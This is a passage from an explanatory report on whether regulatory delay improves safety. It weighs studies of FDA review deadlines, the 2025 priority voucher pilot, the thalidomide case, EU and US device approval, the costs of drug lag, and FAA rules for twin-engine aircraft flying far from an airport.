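| Waiting has option value (Arrow and Fisher) | The decision is hard to reverse, and information arrives during the wait | Nobody learns anything by waiting |
| A longer review improves the decision, by less and less (Carpenter) | Trials continue to produce data during the review | The trials are over and the regulator asks for no new ones |
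| Adoption should be gradual (Acemoglu and Lensman) | Dangers emerge with time at any level of use, and some users cannot switch back | Dangers emerge only through use, or regulation can prevent the misuse |
| Faster growth calls for slower adoption (Acemoglu and Lensman) | Damage exceeds the technology's output and grows with its capability | Damage is small or fixed |
| Faster adoption is better because it reveals harm (Gans) | Harm emerges only through use, in proportion to the amount of use, and adoption is reversible | A small trial is enough to reveal the harm, or an optimistic planner cannot reverse adoption |
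| Approval should be easier, without liability (Henry and colleagues) | The product greatly benefits people other than the company, and the regulator can withdraw it | The wider benefits are small, or withdrawal does not work |

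## Does a longer FDA review make drugs safer?

A drug's main trials are usually over before the FDA's review begins, so extra months of review may do little for safety. A 1992 law let researchers test this because it made reviews much shorter without lowering the standard of evidence. If long reviews had been protecting patients, more harmful drugs should have reached the market afterwards.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

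From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long over drugs it eventually approved. No law penalised it for slowness. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers. In return, it would finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within twelve months for "standard" ones. Congress tightened the standard deadline to ten months in 1997 and renewed the law in 2002 and 2007, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008).

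Review times fell sharply. Economists call this kind of change a natural experiment, because an outside event altered the length of reviews for reasons unrelated to the danger of any particular drug. The experiment is imperfect because the money, the staff and the deadlines arrived together. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA's drug centre employed 1,041 people in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. A review that took half as long with twice the staff may have involved just as much work. If most of the time saved was time that applications had spent waiting in a queue, there is no reason to expect drugs to become more dangerous.

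The deadlines separately affected when drugs were approved. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many, so reviewers had a strong reason to finish in month 12 and much less reason to hurry in month 13. Using records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated that a standard drug still under review in its twelfth month was about 12 times as likely to be approved that month under the twelve-month deadline as before the law. When Congress moved the deadline to ten months, approvals peaked in the tenth month instead. For priority drugs, the chance of approval in the sixth month rose about 17-fold.

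Approvals of priority drugs peaked again in the ninth month, probably because the FDA can extend a deadline by three months if the company sends in major new material late in the review. Approvals still bunch around the deadlines today. For drugs with new active ingredients, the clock now starts about two months after the application arrives, which puts the deadlines at 8 and 12 months. Those were also the median approval times in fiscal year 2025.

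### Are drugs approved just before a deadline more dangerous?

In the best-known test, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied 313 drugs that the FDA had reviewed under the deadlines. They compared the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved earlier or later. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the near-deadline group. The odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

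An odds ratio compares the number of drugs with a problem for each drug without one between two groups. For the near-deadline group, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs were withdrawn if 2% of the other drugs were.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn also found no relation between the length of the review itself and later problems. People quote this result much less often, although it bears more directly on whether delay makes drugs safer. A standard drug approved in month 12, just before the deadline, had been under review for longer than one approved in month 8. If time alone improved safety, the drugs approved early should have had the most problems. Carpenter's summary in the Harvard Gazette, which described drugs "rushed to approval just before the deadline", suggests instead that the drugs approved near the deadline had too little time.

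FDA officials objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected the errors and still found more problems near deadlines, but the odds ratios fell to between 2.1 and 3.6.

Small corrections can have a large effect because withdrawals are so rare. Suppose that 6 of the 97 near-deadline drugs and 3 of the other 216 had been withdrawn. The odds ratio would be 4.7. If a corrected approval date moved one of those six drugs into the other group, the ratio would drop to 2.9, and if two moved, it would drop to 1.9.

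The 2012 study used 337 drugs, covered more years and took more account of differences between diseases. Near-deadline drugs had odds ratios of 6.9 for withdrawals and 3.3 for boxed warnings, and they also had more safety alerts. But the published standard errors imply very wide 95% ranges, about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (one of the FDA's critics of the 2008 study), disputed these results too. The three argued that the new data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they cleaned the data and added those differences, the link was no longer statistically significant and did not hold up when they varied the analysis. That doesn't show the effect is zero, because with so few withdrawals even a doubling of the risk could easily miss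 statistical significance.

A third group of researchers, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), avoided some of this problem by counting new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety announcements as well as withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the products (32%) had at least one such event. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time to a product's first event was 4.2 years.

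Products approved close to a deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of others, with a 95% range of 1.19 to 3.05. This estimate is smaller than the early ones and much more precise. Some of the drugs also appear in the 2012 study, so the result is not fully independent confirmation. It still makes it more likely that near-deadline approvals have somewhat more problems, even if the original figure of 5.5 was far too high.

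### What could go wrong in the last two months

Reviewers who still have doubts about a drug at the deadline can meet that deadline by sending the application back to the company for more work. Carpenter and colleagues point out that this carries much less risk for the FDA's reputation than approving the drug. It is therefore not obvious why a deadline would make the agency approve bad drugs.

They suggest that the damage may come from tasks left until the end. Reviewers usually settle the label's wording late, including the warnings and the list of patients who should not take the drug. In 2003, government inspectors surveyed FDA staff and reported that the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels and made it harder to consult outside experts. A good drug can still hurt people if its label is poor, and the FDA may have to add a missing warning later.

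Some evidence supports this explanation. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under a deadline were significantly less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than other drugs to go before a committee, but the difference was significant in only one of the two analyses. Carpenter and colleagues did not directly test whether hurried labels or the lack of a committee meeting led to the later harm.

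If they are right, the FDA could fix the problem without lengthening every review. It could start work on the label earlier, or allow a few more weeks when an advisory committee needs to meet. Adding six months to every review would help only if reviewers used the time for these tasks, and they might still leave that work until just before the new deadline.

### Do faster reviews lead to more harm overall?

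Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, counted reports of serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and found more of them for drugs with faster reviews. Her analysis adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, how new it was, and the age, sex and illnesses of the patients. She also found more reactions to drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch elsewhere. Grabowski and Wang studied much the same question and found no effect of review time.

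Olson concludes that speed and safety trade off, but notes that any extra risk must be weighed against the benefits, including the years of life patients gain by getting a drug sooner. Olson's study is the best evidence that longer reviews prevent harm. But it relies on voluntary reports of drug reactions, and doctors may report more of them when a new drug is attracting attention.

*Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank et al., Health Affairs, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. About 27 of every 100 later drugs received a new boxed warning or left the market during up to 16 years of follow-up, compared with about 21 of every 100 earlier ones. Shorter reviews could explain the difference, but so could other changes in those years. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings, especially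 after Vioxx. In 1992 it also began granting "accelerated approval", which allows a drug for a serious illness to be sold based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company runs further trials.

Accelerated approval mainly reduces the evidence a company needs before it applies, rather than the length of the FDA's review. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved this way had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events. In the same study, products reviewed in less than 200 days had 0.46 times as many events as other products.

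The quick-review result also complicates the deadline result. A priority drug approved just before its six-month deadline belongs to both groups, because six months is less than 200 days. The two ratios multiply in this type of analysis, so the drug's expected event rate is about 0.87 times that of a drug in neither group. Among products approved near a deadline, those reviewed for more than 200 days therefore had the highest expected event rates.

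The 2012 study also compared priority drugs, which had a six-month review deadline, with standard drugs, which had a deadline of ten or twelve months. Priority drugs did not have significantly more withdrawals, boxed warnings or safety alerts. The estimated odds of withdrawal were almost identical, but this is weak evidence because the 95% range for priority drugs runs from about a fifth of the odds for standard drugs to more than four times those odds.

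### How the choice of drugs could produce these results

The FDA decides which drugs are urgent, and reviewers spend longer on applications that worry them, so review times are not random. Either practice can make a longer review appear to make drugs more or less safe when it has no effect on safety.

| Finding | How it could arise even if review time had no effect on safety |
|---|---|
| More problems after approval near a deadline (Carpenter and colleagues, Downing and colleagues) | Reviewers approve clear cases early and argue over doubtful ones until the deadline |
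| Fewer safety events after reviews under 200 days (Downing and colleagues) | Drugs with clear evidence and few side effects get through quickly |
| More serious reactions after faster reviews (Olson) | The FDA hurries drugs for very sick patients, who have more medical emergencies whatever they take |
| More warnings and withdrawals after 1992 (Frank and colleagues) | Companies developed different kinds of drugs, and the FDA looked harder for problems |

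Selection could also hide a real benefit. If each extra month of review prevents some harm, but the most dangerous drugs get the longest reviews, the two effects could cancel out. Researchers would then find no relation between review time and later problems, as Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn did. Their result is evidence against a large benefit from delay, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

Researchers can adjust for differences that they can measure, such as the type of illness a drug treats. Fricker, writing for the cancer news site ecancer, reports that 60% of the psychiatric drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues had a later safety event, compared with 21.4% of the drugs for cancer and blood diseases. The published ratios adjust for this difference. Without that adjustment, a comparison of fast and slow reviews could partly be a comparison of cancer drugs with antidepressants.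 No outsider can measure well how worried the reviewers were when they read the file, and that difference probably matters most.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to address the problem in two ways. First, they matched each near-deadline drug with a similar drug approved at another time. Second, they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992, when that month had no special importance. Both comparisons supported their main result. But reviews were much longer before the law, so a drug approved in month 11 or 12 had been approved quickly and was presumably an easy case. After the law, month 12 was the last chance to approve a standard drug on time, so approvals in that month would have included more of the difficult cases. The second comparison may therefore have the same selection bias it was meant to remove.

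A convincing test would have to compare similar drugs whose FDA review times differed for reasons unrelated to their risk. A shortage of reviewers in one department would allow a better test than any comparison of urgent and ordinary drugs, as long as the shortage did not also make the reviews worse.

### Reviews of one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much larger cut in review time. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher pilot, companies whose drugs served one of five national priorities could receive a voucher for a decision within one to two months. The priorities included meeting large unmet medical needs, but also lowering prices and manufacturing drugs in the United States. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the standards for safety and effectiveness were the same as for other drugs. A panel of senior officials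 would discuss each application with the reviewers, and the usual department would make the decision.

Part of the time saved came from starting earlier. Companies submitted parts of the application in advance, and the FDA planned to do about 60 days of work before the formal application arrived. So the review time would shrink by more than the time staff spent on the drug did.

Critics thought the target was still too short. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Newsday reported that some staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill had been told they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. If so, the pilot was saving time by reducing review work as well as waiting time.

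The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, asked the FDA to end the voucher pilot. It cited a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, which found that those approved through the agency's faster pathways had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. Some of those pathways also accept less evidence, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a faster review. CSPI also reported that the skin-disease division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and eventually asked for more time. A very fast review of one drug can therefore delay the review of others.

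When only one voucher drug had won approval, Reuters reported delays in the reviews of several others, and two outside experts found the delays reassuring. A deadline should do less damage if reviewers feel free to miss it than if money depends on meeting it.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). On November 12, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the pilot. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched the pilot, left in May. One source said the agency had told companies it was keeping applications open but not moving them forward. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, denied that the pilot was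 over and said the agency was using feedback from a June public hearing to refine it. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the pilot.

The approvals show that the FDA can sometimes decide many months sooner than it usually does, but it is not yet clear how long the reviews took. CSPI calculated an average of 102 days for the first seven approvals, but it counted from the announcement of the voucher, not from the application. The FDA approved one cancer drug three days after its voucher, so it must have done nearly all of the review beforehand. CSPI asked the agency to publish the time from application to decision for every drug in the pilot.

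The approvals show even less about safety. The first came in December 2025, so no voucher drug has been on sale under its new approval for much more than a year, and most have been for only a few months. In the study by Downing and colleagues, half of the products that had a safety event had their first one more than four years after approval. Problems can appear sooner with cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning to the label, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. A clean record in 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence that the voucher drugs are safe.

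Several of the approvals were also poor tests of a fast review, because doctors already knew the product. The first was for an old antibiotic and was meant to strengthen American manufacturing, and the fourth was for a higher dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. The FDA first approved a drug with an entirely new active ingredient under the pilot in April 2026.

Even 12 completely new drugs would be too few to show quickly whether faster reviews make drugs less safe. At the rate that Downing and colleagues found, about four of them would have a safety event within ten years after an ordinary review. If faster reviews roughly doubled that number, to about seven, researchers might need most of the decade to notice. They would still have to rule out the possibility that the FDA had given its vouchers to riskier drugs.

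## Does waiting for other countries' experience make medicines safer, and what does waiting cost?

A regulator can delay a drug by spending longer reviewing the same file, which may do little for safety, or by waiting while patients in another country take the drug. There is better evidence that the second kind of delay prevents harm, but the effect looks modest and depends on other people taking the risk first.

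### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been sold in Europe since about 1957. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had started the month before, because her supervisors expected an easy case. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Kelsey said in an oral history interview for the FDA that she and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application. The chemistry was incomplete, it was unclear how well the body absorbed the drug, and many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Merrell sent more material, but the reviewers found that deficient too, and the company had to resubmit.

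Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. European labels already warned of this, but the FDA's reviewers had not known. Kelsey asked Merrell to question its American investigators, which uncovered several more cases. She then reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might harm a fetus, and asked for evidence about pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do another study but offered to print a warning.

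On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. An Australian doctor, McBride, had reported malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken it, compared with a usual rate of 1.5%, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. A German doctor, Lenz, had also suspected the link. By then companies had sold the drug in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. *Application of sex/gender-specific medicine in healthcare* puts the number of children born with deformities at more than 10,000. The FDA found about 17 such children in the United States.

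Kelsey's requests kept the application open for almost 15 months, which she could not have done by simply leaving it on her desk. They also turned up nerve damage in American patients. The birth defects, however, were discovered through the pregnancies of women abroad, not through her requests. Kelsey said that her objections had been "on theoretical grounds", and the news from Germany surprised her. If every country had held the drug back for the same 15 months, the FDA would have learned nothing about birth defects in that time.

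A fixed waiting period would not necessarily have worked either. Thalidomide had been on sale in Europe for about three years when Merrell applied, so a rule requiring three years of foreign sales would have let it into the United States about a year too early. By then, more than enough pregnant women in Europe had taken the drug to reveal the harm, but there were few useful records. If McBride's figure of 20% was right, a doctor who followed 20 exposed pregnancies would have expected four malformed babies, compared with a usual rate of about one in 60.

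A country that has not admitted a drug can also serve as a comparison group. Weicker, a German investigator, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. This pattern should have implicated thalidomide. But the German manufacturer had given the impression that the drug was on sale in the United States, so Weicker took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that it was harmless.

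Some Americans still received thalidomide during the delay. Merrell had distributed millions of tablets to doctors "for research purposes", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The FDA believed that thirty or forty investigators had the drug, but learned in April 1962 that the number was over 1,000. The FDA linked ten of the American births with thalidomide defects to these tablets and at least seven to tablets from overseas.

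### How much does a launch lag help?

Thalidomide is one case, and people remember it because the delay worked. Grabowski and Wang looked for a general effect in 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. They counted reports of serious reactions in the year of launch and the next two years, and adjusted for sales, type of disease, the drug's novelty, and the patients' age and sex.

The length of the FDA's review made no significant difference to serious reactions or to reactions that put patients in hospital. In one version of the analysis, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reports of deaths per year, but Grabowski and Wang suspect that a few unusual drugs produced this result.

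Drugs with a longer launch lag had fewer serious reports. A drug sold abroad for 12 months before reaching the United States had about 20 fewer a year than one launched first in the United States, when the average was 60. The figure of 20 is approximate. The study's equation implies 28% fewer reports, which is 17 for a drug with the average number and only about five for a drug with the median number, 19. The equation also assumes that each extra month adds less than the one before, and it predicts a reduction of 16% after three months and 34% after two years.

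*Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2004 and also found fewer reactions when the lag was longer. But it found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, which seems to contradict the first finding because the drugs launched first in the United States had no foreign record.

Olson's explanation is that a first launch in the United States may be a sign of a stronger application. Suppose a drug launched abroad would produce 100 reports a year if it reached the United States immediately afterwards. A year's lag might reduce that to 72, using Grabowski and Wang's estimate. A drug good enough to launch in the United States first might produce only 60. In this example, waiting makes the foreign drug safer, but it still produces more reports than the other drug because it was less safe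 to begin with.

Novelty does not explain the result. Olson separated novel drugs from the rest to check whether companies were launching in the United States mostly close copies of existing drugs, whose risks were already familiar. Launching first in the United States was associated with roughly 40% fewer serious reports in both groups.

Both studies could overstate the benefit of a lag, because they count reports of side effects rather than injuries. The FDA especially wants doctors to report serious, unexpected reactions. After a year of foreign sales, fewer side effects are unexpected, so American doctors may report fewer even if patients suffer just as many.

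The studies could also understate the benefit of waiting. They include only drugs that the FDA approved, so both exclude any drug that failed abroad and never reached the United States. Thalidomide, for example, would not have counted in favour of waiting.

Comparisons of Britain and the United States include some of those missing drugs, because Britain admitted many drugs earlier. Abraham and Davis found that Britain had more than twice as many safety withdrawals as the United States between 1971 and 1992, and concluded that American regulation had delayed or prevented the approval of risky drugs. Earlier comparisons by Bakke and colleagues found that safety withdrawals were rare in both countries. Both findings can be true, because Britain's total could be small and still be twice the American one. But a country that admits more drugs will withdraw more of them even if its regulator is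 just as careful. A raw count also doesn't distinguish drugs that the FDA was slow to approve from drugs that it would have rejected anyway.

Experience in one country may also be a poor guide to a drug's risks in another. In July 2002, Japan became the first country to approve gefitinib, a lung cancer drug. Doctors there soon reported a dangerous inflammation of the lungs, and the FDA considered those reports before approving the drug in May 2003. The first American label listed the rate of this inflammation as about 2% in Japan and 0.3% among some 23,000 Americans who had received the drug through an early-access programme. The Japanese doctors had correctly identified the danger, but applying the Japanese rate to Americans would have overestimated their risk about sevenfold.

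### Was Europe too fast with medical devices, or too lenient?

Europe has usually approved new medical devices before the United States. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in the European Union between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% (62 of 232) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% (11 of 77) of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for device type, company size and other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

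This is weaker evidence against fast approval than it looks, because 103 of the 232 devices had no American approval, and the FDA might have refused some of them however long it took.

The two systems also required different evidence. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certified that a device was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that high-risk devices were effective, which often meant a large trial. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the rules for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Before reaching the American market, a stent had typically been tested in trials with 1,313 patients over 28 months, compared with 280 patients over 19 months in Europe. The European figures cover only the one in five products that had a published trial.

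The extra American trials took nine months longer, and stents reached the United States ten months later on average, so testing accounted for almost all of the lag. The lag varied widely for other devices. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median of one month for devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled an existing product, and 36.3 months for those that needed a full new approval. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) examined ten types of heart treatment and found a lag of three to seven years.

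A study by the Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between Europe and the United States for devices sold in both. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* notes that a trade association for device makers paid for the study and that it was not peer-reviewed. Equal recalls also don't show that patients were equally safe. A manufacturer that finds a fault will often recall the device everywhere, so recalls can be equal even if European patients were exposed to the fault for longer. The FDA responded to the study by listing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's effectiveness standard. The FDA chose these cases itself, so they don't show how common such devices were.

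Lower standards of evidence seem to explain Europe's record better than speed does. If the FDA had approved the same devices ten months after Europe did, without asking for larger trials, American doctors would have gained only what Europeans had learned by using them. Grennan and Town found that Europeans learned almost nothing from using stents, because nobody systematically matched the stents hospitals used with patients' outcomes. European doctors did respond to trials. Their use of a stent increased and became more consistent while it was in an American trial, but this didn't happen with stents outside trials.

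The gap has probably narrowed since then, because the European Union tightened its rules in 2017. American evidence is also weaker than its reputation suggests. *From Registry to Reality* points out that even the FDA's most rigorous process for devices requires only a minority of manufacturers to run randomised, blinded trials.

### Who goes first?

A country that waits learns from patients elsewhere who have taken the risk. If every country waits for the others, none of them learns anything. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

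The product from the earlier discussion of option value had an 80% chance of a net benefit of 10 a year and a 20% chance of a net loss of 30 a year, and it would be obsolete in two years. Suppose two countries can each admit it now or wait a year, neither can withdraw it once admitted, and only use reveals whether it is harmful. Each country's expected value then depends on what the other does.

| This country's choice | If the other country admits it now | If the other country waits |
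|---|---|---|
| Admit it now | 4 | 4 |
| Wait a year | 8 | 2 |

Each country would rather admit the product second, but would rather go first than have both wait. Their combined payoff is highest, at 12, when one goes first and the other waits. If they cannot agree on who goes first, and each chooses at random with odds that make admitting and waiting equally good for the other, each will admit the product only a third of the time and both will wait in 44% of cases.

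In this example, the problem disappears if a country can withdraw the product after a year. Going first is then worth 10, which is better than waiting even if the other country has provided the evidence. Good systems for detecting harm and withdrawing products therefore make countries more willing to go first.

Companies decide where to apply, and sick patients press their own governments for access, so some country usually does go first, and increasingly it is the United States. Olson cites figures from Grabowski and Wang showing that the number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Many drugs now launch almost everywhere at once. In Grabowski and Wang's later study, the median lag before American launch was three months for standard drugs and zero for priority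 ones. The FDA can learn from Europe's experience again only if companies launch there first.

A country that approves products slowly can also help one that approves them quickly, if it spends the extra time on testing. Grennan and Town estimate that European patients and hospitals would have been 6.4% worse off in the stent market if the United States had required no more testing than Europe did. Europeans got the stents sooner and then learned from American trials which ones worked. They also calculate that Europe would have gained by making its own trials at least 16 months longer. Their model covers proof of effectiveness, not basic safety rules, and leaves out the effect of costlier trials on what companies try to invent.

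### What patients lose by waiting

From the 1960s to the 1980s, American patients often got new drugs years after Europeans did. William Wardell documented this "drug lag" by comparing the United States with Britain, and his beta-blocker estimate is the best-known figure for the harm to patients. In one comparison that Olson cites, the lags were 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 3.2 years for heart drugs. We cannot infer the number of deaths from the size of these lags, because some of the late drugs were little better than those already on sale.

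In response to the thalidomide disaster, Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs in 1962, made companies prove that their drugs worked, and gave the FDA control over testing (Philipson and Sun, 2007, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*). In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from protection against useless ones.

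Peltzman's critics rightly pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. It fell in Britain too, although less steeply. His estimate also combines the losses from waiting with the losses from a higher standard of proof. When a company abandons a drug because the trials are too expensive, the loss comes from the standard of proof, and a faster FDA review would not bring the drug back.

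The 1992 user fee act allows a cleaner estimate because it shortened reviews without changing the standard for approval. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues calculated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The figure for life-years saved is mostly a conversion from money, not a count of deaths prevented. It equals the estimated gain of $14–31 billion divided by $100,000 per life-year. That gain includes drug companies' profits as well as benefits for patients.

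Comparing the benefits and harms of faster reviews depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at $5.6–16.6 billion at most, and the upper figure values each lost life-year at about $300,000. At that value, the gain from faster reviews is worth only about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower end of that range is below the up to 56,000 life-years lost to reduced safety.

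Olson objects that the estimated gain is probably too high, because economists infer a drug's worth from what people pay for it, and insured patients buy drugs that they value at less than the full price. The estimate of harm covers only drugs that companies later withdrew, and withdrawals were just 3 of the 123 safety events in the study by Downing and colleagues. But it also counts all the harm from those drugs as a result of faster reviews, including harm that a slower review would have missed. Faster reviews probably did more good than harm, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

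Grabowski and Wang cite research suggesting that a one-year delay in approval also raises the cost of developing a drug by 9–10%, because the company's money is tied up for longer. Companies will therefore not pursue some projects that would otherwise have been barely worthwhile.

A deliberate wait for foreign evidence has to make up for all of this. According to Philipson and Sun, 2.5% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1979 and 2002 later left the market. Suppose the FDA had held back every drug it approved for another year, and the wait had revealed all those that would be withdrawn. For each drug it kept out, 39 others would have arrived a year late. The policy would have done more good than harm only if the average withdrawn drug did more harm than 39 average good ones do good in a year. This leaves aside milder problems that a new warning could fix. In practice, a year's wait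 would have caught far fewer bad drugs, given how long safety problems usually take to appear.

Waiting has a better balance of benefit and harm if the regulator delays only drugs that patients can easily do without. Thalidomide was a sleeping pill, and Americans already had others. Merrell argued that its pill was safer because people could not use it to kill themselves. That was a real advantage, but Kelsey judged that it did not outweigh the remaining uncertainty about the drug. The same 15-month delay would have been much harder to justify for the first effective treatment of a fatal disease.

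## Does slow certification make aircraft safer?

From 1985, the FAA normally required a new twin-engine airliner to fly a fixed number of hours in ordinary service before it could fly far from an airport. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually use whatever foreign experience exists when a company applies. In 1995 the FAA let the Boeing 777 replace most of the required service hours with tests, and its engines turned out to be about as reliable as those that had completed the hours. The Boeing 737 MAX spent five years in certification, but nobody corrected a fault that killed 346 people within two years of the aircraft's approval.

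### From application to certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The date of the manufacturer's application generally fixes the rules the design must meet. An application for an airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A company that runs out of time may have to apply again and meet newer rules, so a delay can make a design safer even if nobody learns anything new about the design.

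The company and the FAA then agree how to show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. FAA staff check some of the results and leave others to company employees authorised to act for the agency. Near the end, the aircraft flies much as it would for an airline, to show that its systems work reliably. These flights total at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine.

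The FAA wants any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A few hundred hours of test flights cannot show that, so certification depends mostly on engineers working out which faults would be dangerous and triggering them in tests. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and the manufacturer report problems, and the FAA can order changes through compulsory "airworthiness directives".

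### Earning longer flights through service

American rules have long kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine fails. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule, reports that aircraft piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours in 1952. Jet engines were much more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow exceptions, known as ETOPS, that extended the limit in steps.

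| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | First allowed | Service normally required |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | February 1985 | Individual approval, first used by a TWA Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris |
| 120 minutes | June 1985 | 250,000 engine-hours worldwide for that aircraft and engine, and a year's experience for the airline |
| 180 minutes | December 1988 | A year of 120-minute flights |
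| 207 minutes | March 2000 | 180-minute approval, plus extra equipment |
| 330 minutes | December 2011 | A year of 240-minute flights |

Each hour a twin-engine aircraft flies counts as two engine-hours. The engines could have no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute flights, and no more than 0.02 for 180-minute flights. The required 250,000 engine-hours were enough to test these limits, because over that time an engine that only just met the first would shut down about 12 times, and one that only just met the second would shut down 5 times.

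Early service revealed problems. DeSantis quotes an FAA official who was "a little surprised" by how often engines gave trouble in the first six months. Of the first 13,000 ETOPS flights, 21 turned back or diverted. In three cases, maintenance mistakes caused oil shortages that forced the crew to shut down an engine. Airline mechanics made these mistakes, so a manufacturer's tests might not have revealed them. The distance limit kept crews within two hours of an airport while the airlines learned.

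Ordinary service was a poor test of the emergency itself, because engines seldom failed far from land. In 1987 the FAA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the rules. They criticised the agency for not requiring airlines to practise long flights on one engine. Some airlines had done so voluntarily and found problems that needed fixing. The researchers thought it odd that passengers might be on board the first time a crew flew an approved emergency procedure.

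### How the 777 replaced the wait with tests

Boeing designed the 777 to cross oceans, but under the existing rules it would have spent its first year or two mostly on domestic routes. Airlines did not want to wait, and Qantas had already chosen a General Electric engine over Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 because the PW4000 had not yet run enough hours to qualify.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) for the 777 allowed 180-minute flights from the start if Boeing met five requirements. Boeing had to design the engines to avoid shutdowns and make any shutdown survivable. It had to correct every known cause of shutdowns on earlier aircraft and prove in tests that the corrections worked. Failures during testing had to be as few and as minor as on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. Boeing also had to report and fix any problems that appeared later.

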